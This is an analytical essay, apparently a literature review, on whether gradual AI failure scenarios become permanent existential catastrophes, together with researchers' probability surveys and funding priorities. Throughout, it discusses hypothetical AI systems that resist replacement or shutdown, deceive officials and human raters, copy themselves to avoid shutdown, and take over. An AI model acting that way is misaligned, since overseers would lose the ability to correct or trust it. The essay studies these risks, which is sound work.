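Even if governments never reach such a bargain and people hand most decisions to AI systems with the wrong aims, people might later take back control. A bad century that people eventually put right would not be an existential catastrophe, however much harm it did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as existential only if people have permanently lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. The stories therefore describe an existential catastrophe only if they end in lock-in, the point after which nobody can reverse a bad state of affairs. Part I of the 2019 essay hardly argues that this would happen.

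### Systems that give way and systems that resist

A city's police force might run on an AI system that hides crimes to keep the reported figures low, until the city finds out and orders a replacement. If the system allows this, the harm ends once a better one is running. If it resists, by deceiving officials or using the force's weapons, the scenario becomes one of AI systems seizing power, and it adds no second danger for someone who already worries about that.

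In 2021, Richard Ngo found it plausible that AI systems would learn the wrong goals, but was less convinced that Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario would end in catastrophe. He wrote that Christiano at least had to explain why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. He guessed that the systems might not allow it.

Christiano replied that people could keep working on the problem and keep failing, partly because they might have very little time. In his AXRP interview that year, he said he expected roughly one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. The cost of getting the same work from an AI system halves in something like a year. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work, but when AI replaces researchers and laborers, halving the cost is more like doubling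 the workforce.

A shortage of time explains why a repair would come late, but not why it would never come, because an obedient system would be no harder to replace later. In reply to Ngo, Christiano said that people would eventually try to replace the deployed systems and fail. Either the systems would openly refuse, as in Part II, or everything would look fine because people had permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect what was going on, especially away from Earth.

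He gave Filan a similar account of why people could not take back work they had delegated. They would have no similarly efficient alternative, and if there were 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the systems could stop them. He nevertheless expected most failures to be quiet. He compared them to the situation of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and can never find out whom to hold accountable. He thought violent conflict was more likely if people were really unhappy and pushed back. On this account, the decline is peaceful only because hardly anyone resists it, so it belongs to the second half of the dilemma.

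Carl Shulman thought a half-failed world would either recover or lose nearly all control, but he allowed one exception in the comments under *What failure looks like*. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. If power were closely balanced, both kinds of state could last, and humans would have permanently lost control of most of the world, but not all of it.

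### Clarke's five mechanisms

In 2020 Clarke tried to supply the missing argument for Part I by describing five mechanisms that could make the measured-goals scenario permanent. Three mainly cause delay, and the other two are supposed to turn that delay into lock-in.

Short-term incentives could lead a police chief to keep a crime-prediction algorithm after learning that it is biased, because dropping it could raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Rohin Shah questioned the example because he wasn't sure that, on reflection, people would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the algorithm might entrench it or set a precedent. Even if the example is sound, the incentive lasts only as long as the chief's superiors judge the chief by reported crime, and they can change how they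 do so.

The second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from a bad system block its regulation. Clarke cites five oil companies that spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 onward. They aimed to weaken climate legislation, which falls well short of preventing it permanently.

Clarke's third mechanism is honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong. If AI systems raise reported safety, life satisfaction and GDP, all the figures will support defenders of the arrangement, while critics will have only a vague sense that life could be better. A society could argue about this for a very long time, as people still argue about capitalism. But this mechanism requires the figures to go unchallenged, and the police inspectors in England and Wales showed that an outside check can discredit such figures.

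Dependency is harder to dismiss as a reason the loss of control might be permanent. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the network and would try to refute the research, but they would hardly switch the power off. Farming, a historical example, may have made the average life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labor and a poorer diet, but a community that had farmed for generations had too many people to feed by hunting and had probably forgotten some of the skills it required.

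Both cases show that people can be unable to give up a technology, but not that they are unable to improve or replace it. A country can replace its coal plants without cutting off electricity. Similarly, an economy that can't do without AI could still swap one AI system for another, provided somebody can tell which is better. This condition makes Clarke's point about lost skills more serious than it first appears. If AI doctors lead a country to close its medical schools, it loses its human doctors and also the people who could judge whether the next AI doctor is an improvement.

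The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems themselves, and much depends on how far ahead they plan. A police system that only minimizes the day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain. It would have no reason to campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, since that would take more than a day to reduce complaints. A system with longer-term aims might divide its opponents, cut funding for research into its replacement, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Clarke thought people's prospects were better with systems that plan only for the short term. Vanessa Kosoy replied that anyone seeking economic, political or military gain has strong incentives to build systems that plan for the long term, because such planning helps achieve those gains.

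Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Tribes that traded with the British got guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so no chief could easily refuse to trade. The Māori were better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 alone the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke land agreements, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and fought wars to keep control. By 1872 the British had a large share of the power over the country's future.

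Shah thought this was quite close to how he would expect such a failure to happen, and he gave the most weight to dependency and opposition. The parallel is good, but it supports those who see only one risk. Trade and rivalry between tribes explain how the British gained their position, but they kept it because they had their own aims and were willing to use force.

### Whether this is a separate risk

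One forum commenter asked whether each mechanism on Clarke's list could plausibly make misaligned AI an existential catastrophe, and whether it would work if no AI system sought power. The commenter thought none met both conditions. Incentives and disagreement cause trouble today, but the commenter saw no reason why they should be much worse in several hundred years. In the commenter's view, regulatory capture is a worry about the people who own AI, so making systems obey their owners would not help. The commenter also argued that people can fix a system they depend on. Banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube has already changed its recommendation algorithm, which originally maximized clicks, to learn from users' feedback. Opposition failed the second condition because the commenter considered it a form of power-seeking.

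The commenter concluded that the measured-goals scenario is a kind of power-seeking risk, and Christiano agreed. He thought that without power-seeking to make the problem permanent, poor measurement might prevent people from using AI to improve things like governance. He compared that to the failures of the education system and called it a missed opportunity rather than an existential risk.

This is mostly convincing, though the commenter requires too much of the mechanisms that cause delay. They only have to last until something irreversible happens, not get worse over the centuries. They have lasted that long with climate change, where Clarke notes that physics makes the changes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues quote an early version of this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a decline might take a long time, while choices made near the start determined whether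 it was inevitable.

People might also stop wanting to reverse the loss of control, even if no AI system would resist them. Christiano described this to Filan as a danger distinct from misalignment. If AI does much of a society's thinking, its members may come to want different things and be content with the result, with nobody outside the society to point out the mistake and let it try again. But it is difficult to say when such a change is a catastrophe, since people's values have always changed, and few would want their ancestors to have been able to prevent that.

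### Extinction without an attack

The most direct challenge to lock-in was a 2024 LessWrong post that put the chance that either scenario in the 2019 essay would lead to an existential catastrophe below 0.1 percent. Its author reasoned that each AI system in the story must be far from able to take over the world, because otherwise the first conflict over resources would set off a takeover and prevent the slow decline. Each system would probably run less than 1 percent of the world. The systems would have different goals, since one might work for an American advertising company and another for the Chinese military. People would also deploy them years apart, leaving time for lawsuits and new rules after each failure.

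The author therefore expected separate accidents at different times. These might do great damage, but isolated peoples in the Amazon would survive them because they don't depend on AI. Even the collapse of the Roman Empire was not permanent, because civilization recovered in about a thousand years.

One commenter replied that the number of AI systems and their lack of coordination were almost irrelevant. The commenter argued that species usually die out because a much more powerful species changes their environment until they can't live in it, not because it hunts them down. The author had predicted public outcry and regulation if an automated company used up too much oxygen, as in Critch's story. The commenter thought that would work only early on. Later, AI systems would decide the outcome among themselves, and human objections would matter only if some system happened to take them into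 account. Another commenter compared humanity to chimpanzees, which people have nearly wiped out without any overall plan, and put the chance of human extinction in this scenario at about 90 percent.

The gap between the 0.1 and 90 percent estimates comes mostly from different starting assumptions. The author assumed modest systems under working governments, while the commenters assumed systems already much more powerful than people. After reading the replies, the author accepted that Christiano probably had stronger systems in mind and became less confident about any upper limit. The author still thought extinction unlikely, because a journalist AI would expose a chief-executive AI that endangered the air supply, and a policymaker AI would then act. This hope is reasonable if the journalist AI reports what people need to know, but the watchdogs in the sensor story fail to do that.

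The comparison with other species resolves part of the dilemma. Extinction is permanent whether or not anyone intended it, so the systems don't need to be hostile. But animals can't file lawsuits or switch off a factory, and people running out of oxygen would try to do both. The commenter's argument works only if people have already lost the power to succeed, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late.

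Another participant suggested that a society might survive but stay badly run forever because nobody could change it. The author objected that a definition this broad would include everything wrong with the world. Clarke had already shown how much the answer depends on what becomes permanent. People might slowly die out, as insects do now. They might live without disease but also without freedom, in addictive virtual worlds. Or they might live well, perhaps better than today, but use only 1 percent of the space resources humanity could otherwise have reached. The last outcome is an existential catastrophe only if one measures humanity's potential by what it could achieve beyond Earth.

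### Collapse after many smaller harms

The loss of control could also be permanent without AI systems holding power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash in the blackout, people riot, and governments busy with their own crises can't organize a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A stronger society might have recovered from the same attack in about a month.

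Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly but poor evidence that it would be permanent, because the economies and supply chains recovered. In her scenario, survivors would also have to fail to rebuild over the following centuries, and interconnection alone doesn't explain why they would.

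*Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička, disputes how the collapse would come about. Jedlička points out that the feedback in both this scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse. For instance, rising unemployment weakens institutions, and weak institutions handle unemployment badly. Neither scenario includes feedback that counteracts the decline, although people who believed they were losing their livelihoods and their say in politics would presumably organize. He finds it implausible that societies would never reflect on what is happening to them, and thinks this omission makes the scenarios less likely to come true as written.

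Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to recognize the threshold beyond which corrective feedback fails. Jedlička's objection is not entirely reassuring. He expects major social conflict, possibly well before the most advanced AI arrives. Such conflict could stop a gradual decline, but it could also bring on a sudden disaster.

### How to count the risks

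Sienicki and Sienicki warn that existential outcomes can overlap. Adding the probabilities of overlapping outcomes counts some possible futures more than once.

| What happens | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI systems seize power suddenly | 4 |
| A gradual failure becomes permanent because AI systems resist replacement | 6 |
| A gradual failure becomes permanent for another reason | 2 |
| People do not permanently lose control | 88 |

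A reader asked about the risk of an AI takeover might well count the first two rows and answer 10 percent. Asked about gradual failure, the same reader would count the second and third rows and answer 8 percent. These answers add up to 18 percent because the six cases in the second row are counted twice. Only 12 of the 100 cases end in a permanent loss of control.

If "takeover" means only the sudden kind, the two risks can be added, 4 percent and 8 percent, for a total of 12 percent. Survey answers can also be added if respondents are told to put each future under only one heading. How much a story should change a reader's estimate also depends on what the reader had already counted. Someone who had thought only of sudden takeovers should go from 4 to 12 percent on accepting the gradual route. Someone who already feared all kinds of misaligned systems was at 10 percent and should add only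 the 2 cases in the third row, which might include an unrecoverable collapse or a poisoned atmosphere that nobody understood in time.

Clarke suggests that a gradual failure might make other catastrophes more likely, in which case it can matter a great deal even if it adds no catastrophes of its own. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that society drifts into heavy reliance on systems with bad aims, and that a takeover follows in 20 percent of those futures but in only 5 percent of the rest. The total risk of catastrophe is 9.5 percent, all of it from takeovers. If the reliance causes the higher risk, preventing it would lower the total to 5 percent.

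## What researchers' probability estimates show

Few researchers have given separate figures for sudden and gradual failure. The fullest set comes from a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent in August 2020 to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five, or 56 percent, replied.

### The survey of August 2020

Respondents estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred, supposing that AI had led to an existential catastrophe. In the one labeled "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two others were the influence-seeking and measured-goals scenarios from Christiano's 2019 essay. The last two were a war between humans that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. The survey also included an option for "other scenarios".

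The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Few respondents thought the five were about equally likely, even though the medians were close. About 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one person. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2, on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty people have about a fair die. Clarke and his colleagues had asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is not much time for a question like this.

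Respondents had to exclude from the measured-goals scenario any case in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred, so its figure is easy to misread. For example, a respondent might have thought that badly measured goals would be central to 20 of every 100 AI catastrophes, and that influence-seeking systems would eventually take control in 15 of those 20. That respondent should have entered 5 percent for measured goals. Christiano thinks the measured-goals scenario becomes permanent mainly through power-seeking, so anyone who fully agreed with him should have entered a very low percentage.

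Seen that way, a median of at least 10 percent is surprisingly high. The survey's wording may partly explain this. In the measured-goals scenario, people permanently lose "some influence" over the future, whereas in the influence-seeking scenario they die out or lose all of it. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented, had someone built one. Clarke and his colleagues had intended to include such cases but weren't sure that respondents had understood this.

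Clarke and his colleagues also found that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is weak evidence for the influence of the 2019 essay, in which Christiano wrote that failure probably wouldn't look like that scenario, because respondents were recalling their earlier views and some had presumably changed their minds before the essay appeared. Clarke and his colleagues suggested that respondents might have come to expect some other disaster to happen first.

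The survey took place 17 months after the 2019 essay and seven months before Critch published his story, so it can't show any effect of the production web or the sensor story.

### Turning a share into a probability

The survey's figures are shares of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, so they don't show how worried anyone was about gradual failure. A scenario's unconditional probability is its share multiplied by the respondent's overall probability. A respondent who gives the measured-goals scenario a 12 percent share and puts the overall probability at 10 percent believes there is a 1.2 percent chance of that kind of catastrophe.

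| Overall chance of an AI catastrophe | Share of 5% | Share of 12% | Share of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 21% |

The same respondents also estimated the overall risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey's unpublished full results, reports a median of about 10 percent and a range of 0.1 to 100 percent. Respondents at the two ends of that range could agree that the measured-goals scenario accounts for 12 percent of the risk and still differ a thousandfold on its probability, which would be 0.012 percent for one and 12 percent for the other.

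Multiplying the two medians doesn't necessarily give the group's median probability for the scenario either. Suppose three researchers put the overall chance at 1, 10 and 70 percent, and the scenario's share of it at 10, 50 and 5 percent respectively. Both medians are 10 percent, so their product is 1 percent. But the researchers' own probabilities for the scenario are 0.1, 5 and 3.5 percent, with a median of 3.5 percent.

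The overall estimate also depends heavily on who answers and how they are asked. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed 44 researchers from a similar community. He asked only about AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended, which should be less likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. His median was still 30 percent, three times as high. At least five of his respondents worked at MIRI, where people tend to be very pessimistic, compared with one known respondent in the 2020 survey. Clarke and his colleagues had also offered fourteen answer options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If changes like these can triple the result, nobody could detect a story's effect by comparing one survey with the next.

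### What individual estimates measure

Researchers' personal estimates are often called p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term for the probability of human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Even one person's estimates, such as Christiano's, can be hard to compare with each other.

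| Date | What Christiano estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Expected value the future loses because people fail to align AI | 10% |
| 2021 | The same | 10–20% |
| 2023 | Probability of an AI takeover | 22% |
| 2023 | Probability that most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

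The first two rows give an expected loss, unlike the rest, so the last column alone doesn't show that Christiano became much more worried. Expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the share of the future's value it destroys. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded five months after the 2019 essay, he called his 10 percent "kind of a random number" and added that even unaligned AI was probably not that bad. If a future run by unaligned AI would be worth half as much on average, a 10 percent expected loss implies a 20 percent chance of that future, almost the same as his 2023 figure for a takeover. If it would be worth nothing, the implied chance is 10 percent, and his estimate roughly doubled in four years.

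None of the 2023 figures is for gradual failure alone. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides the 46 percent into 22 for an AI takeover, 9 for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other irreversible mistakes, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. The sensor story ends in a takeover, so it belongs in the 22 percent, which also includes takeovers with no long decline beforehand. A society that gradually came to want the wrong things would fall under the 15 percent. Christiano also warned that his answer to such questions might be 33 percent one day and 66 the next.

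His most recent statement, written when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gives no probability. He wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This prediction applies only if alignment doesn't improve enough. Someone who thinks alignment probably will improve enough could still believe it, so it isn't necessarily more pessimistic than a 22 percent chance of takeover, though it sounds more alarming.

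When asked in 2019 what would change his mind, Christiano mostly named things people could observe, including whether AI systems start behaving well in order to betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it, and whether they exploit knowledge their overseers lack. He also wanted to see how institutions handled similar problems. He has not attributed a change in any of these estimates to his own stories or to Critch's.

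Rohin Shah and Ben Garfinkel both published estimates lower than those in Bensinger's survey. Shah counted only AI systems that work against people, so his figure excludes gradual failures without such systems and can't be compared directly with Christiano's 46 percent.

### Surveys since 2023

Most larger surveys have covered sudden and gradual failure in the same question. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Kestin and Soares (2026) compare these figures with their own results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

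In February 2026, 59 existential-risk researchers invited to a summit on the subject estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another doubted that most people control their lives even now. A single percentage does not separate the two outcomes or show that respondents disagreed about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

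International reports on AI safety use similarly broad categories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it, and reports no expert consensus on how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

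Other forecasters define a catastrophe by the number of deaths. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI capabilities progress slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if they progress rapidly. The ending of the sensor story would probably count. The measured-goals scenario wouldn't count if people stayed alive and comfortable, and the production web would count only if people died quickly enough. These estimates therefore show that the experts think fast progress is more dangerous, but not whether they expect people to lose control gradually.

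The experts also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In that case, institutions would fail gradually, but people would still be in charge.

Some surveys separate the causes of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The risk closest to Critch's story is competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. They gave dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and cyberattack, a 21.5 percent chance.

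These percentages are high because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than the end of human control. The risks also overlap. The experts put 18 of the 24 at 10 percent or more, and if those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent. The figure for competitive dynamics is not an estimate of the probability of anything resembling the production web.

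### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested more directly whether arguments change these estimates. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them forecasters with excellent records, read the same material and debated it. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

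The worried group's median odds fell by a quarter, and the skeptics' rose by a fifth. The skeptics' change was about the size Bayes' rule would give for someone who read a story that was easy to write whether or not it was true. The debate may have had less effect than even these small changes suggest, since many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they heard in it. The organizers found that both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between them.

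The groups were much closer about the long run. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. Nearly everyone also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The groups disagreed about what would happen afterward. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

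That difference of four centuries matters for the gradual-failure stories because the skeptics seem to doubt the second step of the argument, in which people hand control to AI systems, or at least to think it would take hundreds of years. They could still expect a handover to go badly, and some of them considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. But displacement wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because people might give control to AI systems that share their values.

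The groups also disagreed about what kind of evidence should count. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics generally wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. A hypothetical scenario is unlikely to close more of the gap than a demonstration in a real system.

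The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they don't represent experts as a whole. People with less settled views might change their estimates more. The institute's questions for future work include how participants' own stories about AI affect their forecasts.

### Whether the stories changed anyone's estimate

Nobody appears to have tested whether the gradual-failure stories change people's estimates by asking the same question before and after they read one, and comparing them with people who read something else. The closest experiment is in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements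 before and after reading, including one about whether people had overstated the risk of catastrophe.

Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the news article. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI rather than slowly accumulating structural harms. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. None of the texts described a gradual failure, and an expert who found rapid progress implausible might react differently to a scenario that unfolded over decades.

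Kestin and Soares measured a larger change among the public. They surveyed the audience before and after Soares's March 2026 talk at Harvard about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the 89 matched pairs of answers, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

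An hour of argument can therefore change newcomers' estimates, at least immediately afterward. But there was no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They had also chosen to attend, and their estimates were already about 50 percent beforehand. LessWrong readers in 2019 resembled the better-informed attendees, whose estimates changed least. If the stories worked in the same way, they would have changed estimates mainly among people new to the subject, whom surveys of established researchers would not include.

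Researchers can also say that a story changed their mind, but in the clearest example, Richard Ngo lowered his credence in the influence-seeking scenario after rereading it. The person who wrote the 2024 post with the 0.1 percent limit also changed their view, but because of readers' replies rather than the essay.

Some evidence suggests that the 2019 essay changed how people pictured the danger. Shulman and a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* both complained that the essay's original wording had misled journalists, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A reader who accepted that argument might lower their estimate for sudden failure from 10 percent to 5 and assign the other 5 to gradual failure, leaving the total at 10 percent. Another reader might keep a 5 percent estimate for sudden failure and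 add 5 for gradual failure. The two would have looked the same in the 2020 survey, although only the second had become more worried.

A well-informed reader could take a story seriously and still lower their estimate of the total risk, if the story convinced enough people to work on a real problem. Most researchers' estimates allow for the work that others will do to prevent a disaster. The respondents in 2020 put the risk at about 25 percent if nobody made a directed effort to reduce it, compared with their overall median of 10 percent. In 2023, Christiano thought the chance of the first AI systems taking over would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it, and 15 percent given the efforts he expected.

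A better study would randomly assign readers to the sensor story or to an equally detailed account of AI going reasonably well. It would ask for the total risk, the part that comes from gradual failure, and the risk if nobody tried to prevent it, and repeat the questions some months later. If changes in individual estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a panel that could support such a study. The institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that it asked panelists to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, a question it had first put to the panel in the summer of 2025.

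## What changed in research priorities

In response to the futures they described, Critch asked for more research on interactions among many AI systems and institutions, while Christiano thought it more urgent to build systems that try to do what their operators want. Rohin Shah leaned toward Christiano's view after comparing the two 2021 stories. Funders have since paid for both kinds of work, but documents citing either story as a reason are hard to find.

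### Many systems or one

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suspected that changing the terms of competition might be easier than aligning or shutting down companies one at a time. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade everyone to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay away. Someone who knows which pressure keeps a process going can also act on that pressure without predicting whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first.

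Critch described this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. He wanted researchers to work out how much competitive pressure an industry could safely bear, and what its members would need to see before they accepted new rules as more cooperative. He worried that few people thought in technical terms about both existential risk and group processes. Many of those who study group processes work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems in a shared environment and studies how they form alliances or exhaust a common resource. Critch suggested that these researchers might start with very fast stories, in which machines take almost every step and a computer scientist can specify all the steps, and then see what changes when people take some of them more slowly.

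One of his shorter stories illustrates a risk he thought work on single systems would miss. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each promises all-out retaliation if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. The outcome is the same whether the system launches the missiles itself or misinforms officers who have orders to launch them.

Suppose each of the two systems gives one false alarm in a thousand years on average, and every false alarm starts a war. The chance of war within 50 years is then about 10 percent. Engineers who halved the rate of false alarms would lower the chance of war to 5 percent. Diplomats who arranged for nine out of ten false alarms to end in a phone call would lower it to 1 percent, and both changes together would lower it to half a percent. Neither system in the story disobeys anyone, so making them more obedient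 to their operators would not help directly.

Christiano preferred intent alignment because of his argument about the loyal company: loyal systems would warn their owners about a shared loss and help them negotiate a way to avoid it. In the war story, they would presumably advise against automatic retaliation. Shah guessed that, for technical research at the time, additional work on intent alignment would do more good than work on coordination, but he thought a researcher's own interest in the subject mattered more than that difference.

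Two reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about Critch's post. One called it among the most important ever written on how AI could lead to doom, because it showed that the danger doesn't require one agent to take over the world. The other agreed that structural problems exist but thought the biggest problems were about agents, and called the post a distraction from those.

Critch's argument is stronger where a warning would not be enough, as between rival countries that both see the danger but don't trust each other, while Christiano's is stronger where the systems giving the advice can't be trusted either. Since nobody knows which obstacle will be harder to remove, it makes sense for different people to work on each.

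### Grants and agendas

More than a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forums link to the 2019 essay, including the 2024 post that denied it described an existential risk. These links show that the writers knew the essay, but only an explicit statement would show that it changed what anyone worked on or funded.

A possible early sign of changed priorities is the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), a report on 13 grants worth $415,697. One grant gave $75,080 to Jess Whittlestone, a researcher in Cambridge, to study how short-term and long-term AI policy are connected. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, said he found it easier to judge work on how to think about AI than attempts to change popular opinion about it. He named a paper by Nick Bostrom and a LessWrong post by Christiano, evidently the 2019 essay, as standout examples of the first kind.

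Habryka, one of the fund's managers, admired the essay within six months of its publication but did not give it as a reason for the grant. He thought the other fund managers were excited mainly because they trusted Whittlestone's judgment and valued her experience. Elsewhere in the report, he ranked two other works as the most important writing on AI alignment of the previous year.

Another grant in the same round went to David Manheim, who had already co-written a paper on Goodhart's law. He received $30,000 to model how governments, companies and other parties would behave as stronger AI systems were developed. This subject looks closer to the stories, but it doesn't appear to be why Habryka supported the grant. He said that he wasn't excited about the specific project and supported it because he trusted Manheim to choose good ones.

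The sums were much larger by 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It wanted to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control and to find safety techniques that would still work on far more capable systems. It feared that AI systems might pursue goals nobody had given them, which is closer to the influence-seeking scenario than to the measured-goals one. One research area was AI that tricks human raters into giving it scores it doesn't deserve, much as the systems in the sensor story do. However, the call cites other writings and none of the stories for the claim that capable systems could deceive their overseers.

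The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, does refer to Christiano in a longer guide it published for applicants. It invites them to describe a neglected way in which powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe and names him as a model, again apparently for the 2019 essay. This counts as direct influence because the funder is asking for more work of the same kind. But it sets a high bar for proposals in that area and warns that the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

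Much of the call was about detecting when a system misbehaves and limiting what it can do. Christiano and Shah would have wanted most of the emphasis to be on building AI that does what its developer intended, and one LessWrong reader was sad to see so little about that.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group, which Jan Kulveit helped to found in Prague, studies systems made up of many people and AI agents. Its June 2022 announcement links to Christiano's 2019 essay. Kulveit and his colleagues later relied on the essay for one step of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and several of them organized a workshop in July 2025 on whether any stable society after human-level AI would be good for people. The essay is part of the background to this work, but the group's subject is closer to Critch's, and its founders might well have chosen it without reading Christiano.

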